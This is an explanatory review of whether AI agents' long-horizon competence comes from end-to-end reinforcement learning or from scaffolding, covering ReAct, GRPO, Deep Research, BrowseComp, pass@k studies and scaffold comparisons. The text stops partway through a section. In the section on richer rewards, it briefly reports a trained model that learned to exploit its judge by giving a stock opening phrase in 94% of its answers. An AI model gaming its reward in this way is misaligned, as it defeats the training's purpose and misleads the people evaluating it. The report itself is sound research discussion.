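# End-to-end reinforcement learning and scaffolding as sources of long-horizon competence in AI agents

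## How training and scaffolding each shape an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act repeatedly in an environment, such as a web browser or a code repository. By itself, a language model only takes in and produces text, so to repair a program or track down an obscure fact, it needs software that carries out the actions it writes and feeds back the results. Researchers call this software the scaffold, or harness. It consists of the tools, the instructions in the prompt, any memory kept outside the model, the code that determines what happens and in what order, and calls to other models.

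Developers can improve an agent by writing a better scaffold, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. They can also change the weights through end-to-end agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks with its tools and training reinforces whatever led to success. Since early 2025, researchers at the leading labs have credited this training with much of their agents' progress on tasks with many steps, and some of them doubt that any scaffold could have produced the same progress.

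### The act-and-observe loop

The simplest scaffold is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced what became the standard form of this loop. The model writes a short thought and then an action, the software carries out the action and appends the result to the text, and the model reads everything so far before writing its next thought. When the model answered questions using Wikipedia, its only actions were to search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer.

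In one of their examples, the question is what device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed for. On the first pass, the model writes that it should look up the Apple Remote and issues a search, and the software returns the opening sentences of the article, which mention a media program named Front Row. On the next, the model searches for "Front Row", but the software finds no such page and offers similar titles. The model picks the one about software, although nobody had written a rule for handling a failed search. That page says the keyboard's function keys also work, and the model finishes.

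In 2022, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with one to six worked examples that interleaved thought and action, leaving its weights unchanged. This scaffold beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, by 34 percentage points on simulated household chores and 10 on simulated online shopping. The same paper also gives early evidence for training. When Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 successful trajectories (full records of attempts, including every action and result), an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompted version of a 62-billion-parameter one. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the success on household chores to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, and found that interleaving thought and action contributed little.

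### Training on whole tasks

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of loop to produce its data. The trainer takes a task with a checkable result and has the current model attempt it several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A checker then scores each trajectory only on its final result, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. This score is called an outcome reward.

To turn scores into a change of weights, many groups use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earned reward *R_i*, its advantage is

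$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the words and actions that the model produced in the successful trajectories and lowers it for the others. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move any single probability far in one update. The trainer samples again from the updated model and repeats the cycle over a large set of tasks. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, computes this advantage over whole tool-using trajectories. It also drops the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so that the model explores more.

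Two properties of the formula matter for long tasks. First, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token in an attempt receives the same value. An unnecessary detour at step 12 of a successful run gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem, and the useful steps stand out only over many attempts. Second, if all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that task, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Training of this kind therefore needs a starting model (the model before the training) that already succeeds occasionally. When it does, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare successes: a single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.00 for each success when half the attempts succeed. Researchers disagree about whether this process can create an ability or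 only makes an occasional success reliable, and they argue largely in terms of pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

### Why length is hard

Long-horizon competence is the ability to finish tasks that take many steps, each depending on earlier ones. It might lag behind single-step competence because the risk of error accumulates. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error is fatal, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable has about a 90% chance. The first has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and the second a 693-step task. An improvement that barely shows up on a single-step test can therefore make feasible tasks ten times as long.

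The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that none can be undone. Real agents break both assumptions. In the ReAct experiments, nearly half of a hand-checked sample of failures on Wikipedia questions were reasoning errors, a category that includes runs in which the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering, so one error made the next more likely. Repairing errors improves the chance of success. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten has an effective reliability of 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, though the repairs take some extra steps. Much of the argument over training and scaffolding is about where the habit of noticing and repairing errors comes from. A scaffold can impose a check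 before the final answer, and training can reward runs in which the model went back and tried something else.

Researchers often measure a task's length by the time a human would need for it, rather than by the number of steps, because one agent may take five steps to do what another does in one.

### Deep Research as a test case

OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, became the standard example of what training on whole tasks can do. Given a request, it searches the web for between five and thirty minutes and returns a report with citations. OpenAI started with an early version of o3, then its most advanced reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained Deep Research end to end on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, with a browser and Python as tools, and it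 learned to plan a search of many steps and to backtrack when necessary. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that another model graded the responses during training, using known correct answers for some tasks and rubrics for open-ended ones.

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led OpenAI's Deep Research, argued for end-to-end training in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. At the time, developers commonly built agents as a graph of operations, in which a person lays out the sequence of steps and a language model makes choices at some of them. Tobin, who had built such agents at a startup, said they were quick to prototype but failed in real use because nobody can foresee every situation that will come up. The models also hadn't been trained on the decisions they had to make. Tobin summarized the argument as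 "You get what you optimize for." Fulford doubted that anyone could write a program as flexible as what the model learns in training.

Of these two arguments, only the one about untrained decisions favours training. Rigidity counts against scaffolds with a fixed graph, but not against the ReAct loop, in which a model with frozen weights chooses each next step. The argument about untrained decisions applies to every scaffold around an untrained model, but it is an empirical claim, and the evidence given in the interview is the product's success. Fulford and Tobin also made substantial concessions. Fulford attributed much of the analytical ability to the underlying o3 and thought hand-built graphs sensible for predictable workflows. Tobin would leave hard rules, such as which database an agent must not touch, to human-written code.

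People usually cite numbers from BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search*, human writers worked backwards from a fact to write each question, and confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early Deep Research model all failed to answer it. The last row below postdates the launch comparison. That row and the exact figure for Deep Research appear on Wizwand's leaderboard, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*.

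| System | Reasoning model | Browsing tool | Reinforcement learning with browsing | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing | No | Yes | Not reported | Near zero |
| o1 | Yes | No | No | About 10% |
| Deep Research | Yes (early o3) | Yes | Yes, on research tasks | 51.5% |
| o3, as released in April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of general tool use | 49.7% |

The jump to 51.5% does not isolate the effect of training. Deep Research differs from GPT-4o in its underlying model and its reasoning as well as its browsing training, and it differs from o1 in its underlying model and in having a browser. Isolating the effect of training would require testing the early o3, before any browsing training, in a good loop with the same tools, and the launch results do not include that test. The released o3 offers a closer comparison, since it is a general model and nearly matched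 the specialised Deep Research, but OpenAI had trained it to use tools too, so its result does not settle the question.

Later experiments on the same questions show that other factors also have a large effect on the score. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so that researchers can change the search engine while keeping the model the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a better search engine. Search-R1, an open-source agent trained for search with reinforcement learning, scored 3.86% with the keyword search, so this kind of training does not replace a strong underlying model. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and its tools fixed and changed only how the scaffold managed the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When the window was nearly full,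 the scaffold discarded all earlier results and restarted from the question. It also checked each answer before submitting it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on BrowseComp rose from 58.8% to 72.9%.

Scores now exceed 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for the model of that name, released in September 2026, and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The scaffold can still raise scores at this level. In figures compiled by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. Steel.dev, which ranks more than a hundred results, cautions that the ranking compares whole systems, including tools, computing budgets and context strategies. The benchmark has little room left to separate the best agents. On harder questions that Zhao and colleagues generated from a graph of Wikipedia links, the best model they tested in June 2026, GPT-5.5, scored 34.7%.

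### From AutoGPT to agents that run for days

Opinion about where an agent's competence comes from has shifted since 2023. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and had it split a goal into subtasks and work through them. It drew huge attention, but users soon found that it strayed from the goal and repeated itself. Many developers concluded that they should give the model less freedom. Anthropic's essay *Building Effective Agents* (December 2024) distinguished workflows, in which code fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps, and advised developers to choose the simplest design that works. For well-defined tasks, that was often a workflow or a single call to a model.

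Deep Research appeared less than two months later, and opinion shifted. In March 2025, Alexander Doria argued in the essay *The Model is the Product* that OpenAI had trained a new model rather than wrapping software around o3, and that this model searches "without any external calls, prompts or orchestration". Doria was right that no human-written sequence of steps directs the search, but the quoted claim is overstated, because Deep Research calls a browser and a Python interpreter, which are both parts of a scaffold.

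Shunyu Yao, first author of the ReAct paper and by then a core contributor to Deep Research, published *The Second Half* in April 2025. Yao wrote that "RL finally generalizes", meaning that one recipe now worked for software engineering, competition mathematics and controlling a mouse and keyboard. Yao gave much of the credit to what models learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Tobin made a similar point in the podcast, saying that researchers a decade earlier had tried to use reinforcement learning without a pretrained model to build on. Both accounts treat reinforcement learning as decisive in practice but leave open how much of the ability was there beforehand.

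The agents of 2026 combine extensive training with extensive scaffolding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of the model or other models that work on parts of the task. OpenAI introduced a way for GPT-6 Astra to keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones. Subagents, notes and searchable histories are all scaffolding, so the success of these systems does not by itself show that training has made scaffolding unnecessary.

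The claim that long-horizon competence comes from training can mean three things. The most modest version is that, for a given effort, a developer gains more on long tasks by training the model than by improving the software around it. Comparisons of cost and performance can test this, and the answer may differ between a lab that owns its model and a company that rents one. A stronger version is that training adds abilities, so that the trained model solves tasks the starting model would not solve in any reasonable number of attempts. The strongest is that no scaffold around the starting model could match the trained agent. Fulford's remark about flexibility comes close to this last version, which covers every scaffold anyone might write, so failed scaffolds cannot prove it, and one that matched the trained agent would refute it.

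## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only draws out existing ones

A model that solves more tasks after training may have learned something new, or it may only do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, and some researchers think reinforcement learning does little else.

Those who think reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities cite three findings. First, with enough attempts, the starting model solves at least as many mathematics problems as the trained model. If training created abilities, the trained model would solve problems that the starting model fails however often it tries. Second, the starting model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. Third, some models improve a great deal even when the rewards are random, so that improvement cannot come from information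 in the reward. All this evidence comes from single-turn problems, where the model writes one answer and gets no feedback while working on it.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw *n* attempts at each problem, count the *c* correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked from the *n* without replacement, are all wrong. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k at a large *k* approximates the share of problems it can solve at all.

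Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on competition mathematics for 450 steps. On test problems from the same collection, the share solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the starting model solved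 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. The coding results were nearly the same, except that in one published range of problems the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses explain little of the starting model's lead. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Reduced variety in the trained model's answers does not explain all of the lead either, because the trained model still fell behind when they raised its randomness to match the starting model's. A model trained to imitate a stronger one beat the starting model at every *k*, so the test can detect added abilities.

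Later results are mixed. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that one group found that much longer training does expand what a model can solve, while others attribute such gains to recombining old skills or amplifying latent ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and that these are exactly the problems at the edge of its ability. It proposes a curriculum as the remedy. On this view, Yue and colleagues found a limit of common training recipes, which other recipes might get past.

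### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, rose by 21.4 percentage points, against 29.1 with correct rewards.

Random rewards should cancel out, since they push every kind of answer down as often as up. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to the clipping rule in GRPO. If the rule blocks any change of more than 20% in the probability of a token (a word or part of one), a token already at 0.9 can't rise far enough to be blocked. The rule therefore blocks only its decreases, and random rewards push it up on balance. Training then strengthens whatever habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its reasoning as Python code without running it, and these solutions tended to have better answers. Training with random rewards raised their share from 65% to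 over 90%. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the effects of training with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations: clipping, contamination (test problems that leaked into the model's earlier training data) and the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the starting model, because when two models trained on identical attempts with random rewards, one changed more than the other. It treats random-reward training as a way to measure what a model can already do.

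Some of the reported gains may also come from weak baselines. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized figures and found discrepancies. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which needs no training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on MATH-500, whereas Yue and colleagues measured the same model at 34.5%. The model in that experiment climbed to 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, but learned nothing with half of them reversed. Reversing half leaves the reward with no information, so such rewards don't always help, even within the Qwen family.

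The random-reward result shows that a large score gain can come entirely from drawing out abilities the model already had, but it does not show that correct rewards teach nothing. An experiment that finds large gains on a single model family needs a random-reward control before anyone calls the gains new skills.

### What would count as a new ability

A language model gives every next token some probability above zero. Unless the sampling software cuts off the unlikely ones, a model with unlimited attempts would eventually solve almost anything, and by that standard no training could add an ability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution if *k*, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. Their argument relies on the starting model succeeding within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

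This restriction to realistic budgets matters a lot on long tasks. If the starting model has a one-half probability of getting each step of a 40-step task right, it will finish about once in 10¹² attempts. If training raises that probability to 98%, the model will finish 45% of the time. The starting model could already take every action, so in one sense training only drew out existing abilities, but rerunning that model a realistic number of times would almost never complete the task.

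The same arithmetic is a problem for training, because a model that succeeds once in 10¹² attempts will never earn a reward to learn from. The trainer has to start with shorter or easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. Unlike resampling, a scaffold can retry a single step without rerunning the whole task. If it could check each step reliably and retry until the step was right, it would need about 80 tries in all. If a trained model beats resampling, that is therefore much weaker evidence of a new ability than if it beats every scaffold. How much weaker depends on how well software can check intermediate steps.

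### Agents that search

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to agents. Its measure, pass@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use up to *T* rounds of action and observation. At *T* = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k. *T* matters because some tasks require the agent to see the result of one action before it can write the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must learn who the director is and then look that person up, and making more attempts with one search each cannot replace the second search.

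Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a ReAct loop with one search tool. For each question, the tool searched ten paragraphs, two of them useful, and returned the best keyword match. The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 questions, with a reward for exactly correct answers. They trained another copy to imitate expert trajectories for the same questions. They tested the models on 100 comparison questions, which need two independent searches; 100 bridge questions, where the second search depends on the first; and 100 mathematics problems without the tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds per attempt on the search questions.

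| Test problems (100 of each) | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

The numbers are too small to support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do, specifically on tasks that need sequential searches. Those tasks showed five gains and one loss, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time (an exact two-sided test). Comparison questions produced the same split, so there is no evidence that the effect is specific to sequential searching. Pooling both kinds gives ten gains and two losses, with a probability of about 4%, which is suggestive.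 But imitation raised the mathematics count by five although its training contained no mathematics, so changes of this size can appear without relevant training.

The comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation is firmer. On bridge questions, reinforcement learning solved nine problems that imitation missed, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But much of the gap arose because imitation made the model worse. After imitation training, the model failed seven bridge questions it had previously solved and solved three it had previously missed. Its searches also became less varied, with about 15 different sequences of queries per question, compared with 40 for the starting model.

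After reinforcement learning, the model was slightly less likely to answer a bridge question correctly in a single attempt (33.5%, against 36.3% before), but it did better than the original model when both had about four or more attempts. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the model gained capability but lost reliability. Greater variety in its queries could produce the same results, since the trained model averaged 45.5 query sequences per question. Varying the sampling temperature would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

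Zhai and colleagues themselves conclude that training shifted probability towards strategies the model already had, which is close to elicitation. Both models stopped benefiting from more searches after about two. The starting model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's search queries and lower probability to its reasoning about the results. On all five bridge questions that only the trained model solved, the starting model had found the linking name but failed to use it properly in the next search.

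### Recovering from errors

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader study, mainly with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were navigating a grid (FrozenLake), revising programs after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), calling software functions (BFCL), querying databases (InterCode-SQL) and working in a command line. The trained models stayed ahead of their starting models on every task with up to 128 attempts, and the result held for three training algorithms. This is better evidence than the five bridge questions were that the pass@k curves of trained and starting models can diverge on agent tasks, even though they converge in mathematics.

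The lead depended on the interaction budget (the number of rounds allowed per attempt). The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after GRPO training.

| Task | Full budget (rounds) | Quarter budget, before → after | Full budget, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
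| BFCL | 24 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

The tasks were still solvable under the tight budget, because each round in DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL is a complete submission and a perfect agent could finish in one. The training had evidently not made the model better at solving tasks on the first attempt.

To check this directly, Zhu and colleagues took intermediate situations from runs of the starting model and the trained model, had each model propose 16 next actions in every situation, and scored the proposals. In FrozenLake they computed the exact value of each move, and in DeepCoder-MT they counted the tests that each program passed. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT, but right after an error it did better in 65.7% and 67.3%. When both models continued from the same error,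 the trained model finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

Zhu and colleagues planted those errors by making a bad move or having a smaller model damage the code, and agents may not make such mistakes on their own. A check on BFCL used failed calls from the models' own runs and found a similar difference. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them at the next step, compared with 27.2% for the starting model. Better error correction could explain why the trained model finishes more tasks even though its average step is no better. These results are the most direct evidence so far that training on whole tasks can give a model the habit of correcting its errors.

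The weakness under tight budgets came from the training conditions, which fits Josh Tobin's remark that you get what you optimize for. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of rounds during training and told the model how many remained, its score on DeepCoder-MT rose to 38.1% with a quarter of the budget, above the starting model's score, and reached 61.2% with the full budget.

Zhu and colleagues also asked how likely the trained model's behaviour had been before training. In command-line tasks, the starting model gave the trained model's individual actions only a slightly lower probability than its own. These differences added up over whole successful runs, where the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228, so the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely to write that exact text. The pattern resembles the 40-step example, with familiar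 actions in a combination that the starting model would almost never produce.

But the figure greatly overstates how hard the task was for the starting model, because many different texts solve the same task and any model tends to give its own output a higher probability than another model does. The pass@k curves are a better guide to what resampling could achieve.

Both agent studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents. Both also gave the starting model more attempts but not a better scaffold. A scaffold that prompted the model to reread the last error message before acting might give the starting model some of the trained model's advantage in repair.

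### How much a pass/fail reward can teach

Yue and colleagues suggested that training with many rounds of interaction might overcome the limits they found. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, go much further in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn mostly from their own interaction with the world and to go beyond what human data contains. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by practising against a proof checker.

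Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was much less impressed with current methods in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy compared learning from a final reward to "sucking supervision through a straw" because the model receives one number after minutes of work, and training then reinforces every step of a successful run, including wrong turns. He added that earlier methods were worse.

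The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on this objection in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a pass/fail reward carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway. Ord estimates that ordinary training on text offers about three bits per token, whereas a long agent task may take a million tokens to yield one bit, so the ceiling per unit of computation is roughly a million times lower. By the same measure, the 16,000 attempts in Zhai and colleagues' training run delivered at most 16,000 bits of reward, or two kilobytes. That is little from which to build a skill, but it may be plenty for choosing among strategies the model already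 has.

The bound limits the information gained per attempt, so enough attempts can still teach a new skill. Ord points to Go, where reinforcement learning went far past human play, and infers that it produces deep but narrow abilities. The comparison with Go is imperfect because AlphaGo Zero also learned from the moves its search preferred, a much richer signal than who won. Yue and colleagues also note that language offers vastly more possible actions than Go, and that starting from a pretrained model makes exploration feasible but keeps it close to what the model already knows. Ord acknowledges that partial credit could carry more than one bit and that some bits are far more useful than others. The bound also leaves out feedback from the environment during an attempt, such as error messages, which affects the update as well. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from that kind of feedback.

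Richer rewards help when they are accurate. In FrozenLake, where Zhu and colleagues could compute the true value of every move, rewarding individual steps removed most of the weakness under tight budgets. They could not compute true values for function calls, and there, methods that assign credit to individual steps did no better than rewarding the outcome alone. When another model acts as the judge, the model being trained can learn to exploit it. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model learned that its judge rewarded a stock opening phrase, and 94% of its answers became that phrase.

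Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also estimates, from OpenAI's benchmark results, that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation to think with on each task. Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Even if Ord's ratio is right, it compares how much two methods must be scaled up to improve a score equally, and a lab pays for training once but for longer thinking on every task.

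## How much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

The experiments on search and error recovery do not show whether a better scaffold would have helped the starting model as much as training did. A researcher needs four scores to find out.

| | Minimal scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Neither improvement | Scaffolding alone |
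| Trained model | Training alone | Both |

A developer can compare training alone with scaffolding alone to see which improves the score more. Testing both together shows whether their benefits overlap. If the elaborate scaffold improves the trained model's score less than the starting model's, training already provides some of the scaffold's benefit. If the improvement is larger, the trained model makes better use of the scaffold.

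Most experiments fill only two of these cells, because they hold either the model or the scaffold fixed.

### Post-training and scaffolding around GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compared the effects of post-training and scaffolding on GPT-4 in 2024. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server or answering a question that required browsing. Raw GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, scored 5% in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python. The version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 scored 30% in the same scaffold. METR then built better scaffolds around that version, with tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The most elaborate scaffold generated eight possible actions at every step and carried out the one a second model rated highest. With it, the post-trained model scored 38%, but the increase was not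 statistically significant.

METR did not run the raw model in its best scaffold, so the experiment can't show what scaffolding alone would have achieved. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and expected more work to narrow the gap. Nor does the experiment cleanly separate training from scaffolding, because METR had trained the rating model on 8,947 human judgements of actions.

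OpenAI's post-training at the time mostly made the model follow instructions and was not end-to-end agentic reinforcement learning. The 25-point gain therefore confirms that a raw text predictor makes a poor agent, but it is little evidence of what training on whole tasks does. The experiment also showed that a scaffold can lower performance, since AutoGPT and a popular implementation of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop with the same model.

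### Changing only the scaffold

Early measurements suggested that scaffolding could be a cheap substitute for training. In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed techniques including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on better data. It expressed the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. The gains were typically between 5 and 30, but this range covers all the techniques, not scaffolds alone. The one-time cost was always less than a tenth of the cost of pretraining and often less than a thousandth, although some techniques made each use of the model up to 100 times more expensive.

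Scaffolds for repairing software have taken several forms. SWE-agent (2024) gave the model purpose-built commands for viewing, searching and editing files. Agentless (2024) left the model few choices, because its code fixed the order of the steps for finding the fault, writing a repair and testing it. OpenHands offers many tools and lets the model decide when to use them. The SWE-agent team later wrote mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop that researchers now often use as their minimal scaffold.

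In February 2026, METR tested whether two heavily engineered commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, beat its own general-purpose ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code, which can launch subagents and prompts the model to keep a to-do list, with a ReAct loop. With GPT-5, it compared Codex, a fairly simple loop, with Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of METR's data, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The tasks ran without human input, whereas people usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

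Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ICML 2026). For a given model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing with both models. For example, one tended to sit idle until time ran out, and another tended to run out of turns.

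*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a larger effect. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Within the Claude family, the strongest model gained the most from a better scaffold on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Scaffolds with separate planning steps also recovered from errors more often on these questions than the ReAct loop did, so error recovery, which Zhu and colleagues produced by training, can come partly from a scaffold.

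The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The web tool may also have affected the gap, since the ReAct loop had a different one from the other two scaffolds. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so a separate planning step may have supplied thinking that the model would normally have done itself.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached the most favourable conclusion about scaffolds, using public results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which explained about half of the variation in scores. When they added either the model or the scaffold as a predictor, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than the model did. In the best cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one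 at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in algorithms takes roughly two years to cut prices that much.

These results are compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things. Suppose a model solves the same 60 of 100 tasks in two scaffolds but uses 40 times as many tokens in one. The scaffolds would have equal pass rates but very different prices for the same performance. The studies also compared different scaffolds. METR compared competent general loops with each other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with a single general one, in which the model must write every action as Python code. They acknowledge that a different baseline would have given different results, and that the specialised scaffolds may suit their benchmarks too closely to work elsewhere.

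All 18 models in Gundlach and colleagues' data were recent frontier models, and they differ from one another much less than raw GPT-4 differs from its post-trained version. A factor that varies little can't explain much variation, however important it is. Controlling for price also removes part of the advantage of expensive models. The finding is useful to a company choosing among today's models and scaffolds, but it doesn't measure what training contributed to those models. The same limit applies to all of these 2026 comparisons, because every model in them had already been trained extensively.

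### Changing only the training

In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement of the effect of training alone. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to repair software using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, and tested it in that scaffold before and after training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from 41.8% to 56.4%. This is an increase of about 73 solved issues, far more than chance would produce.

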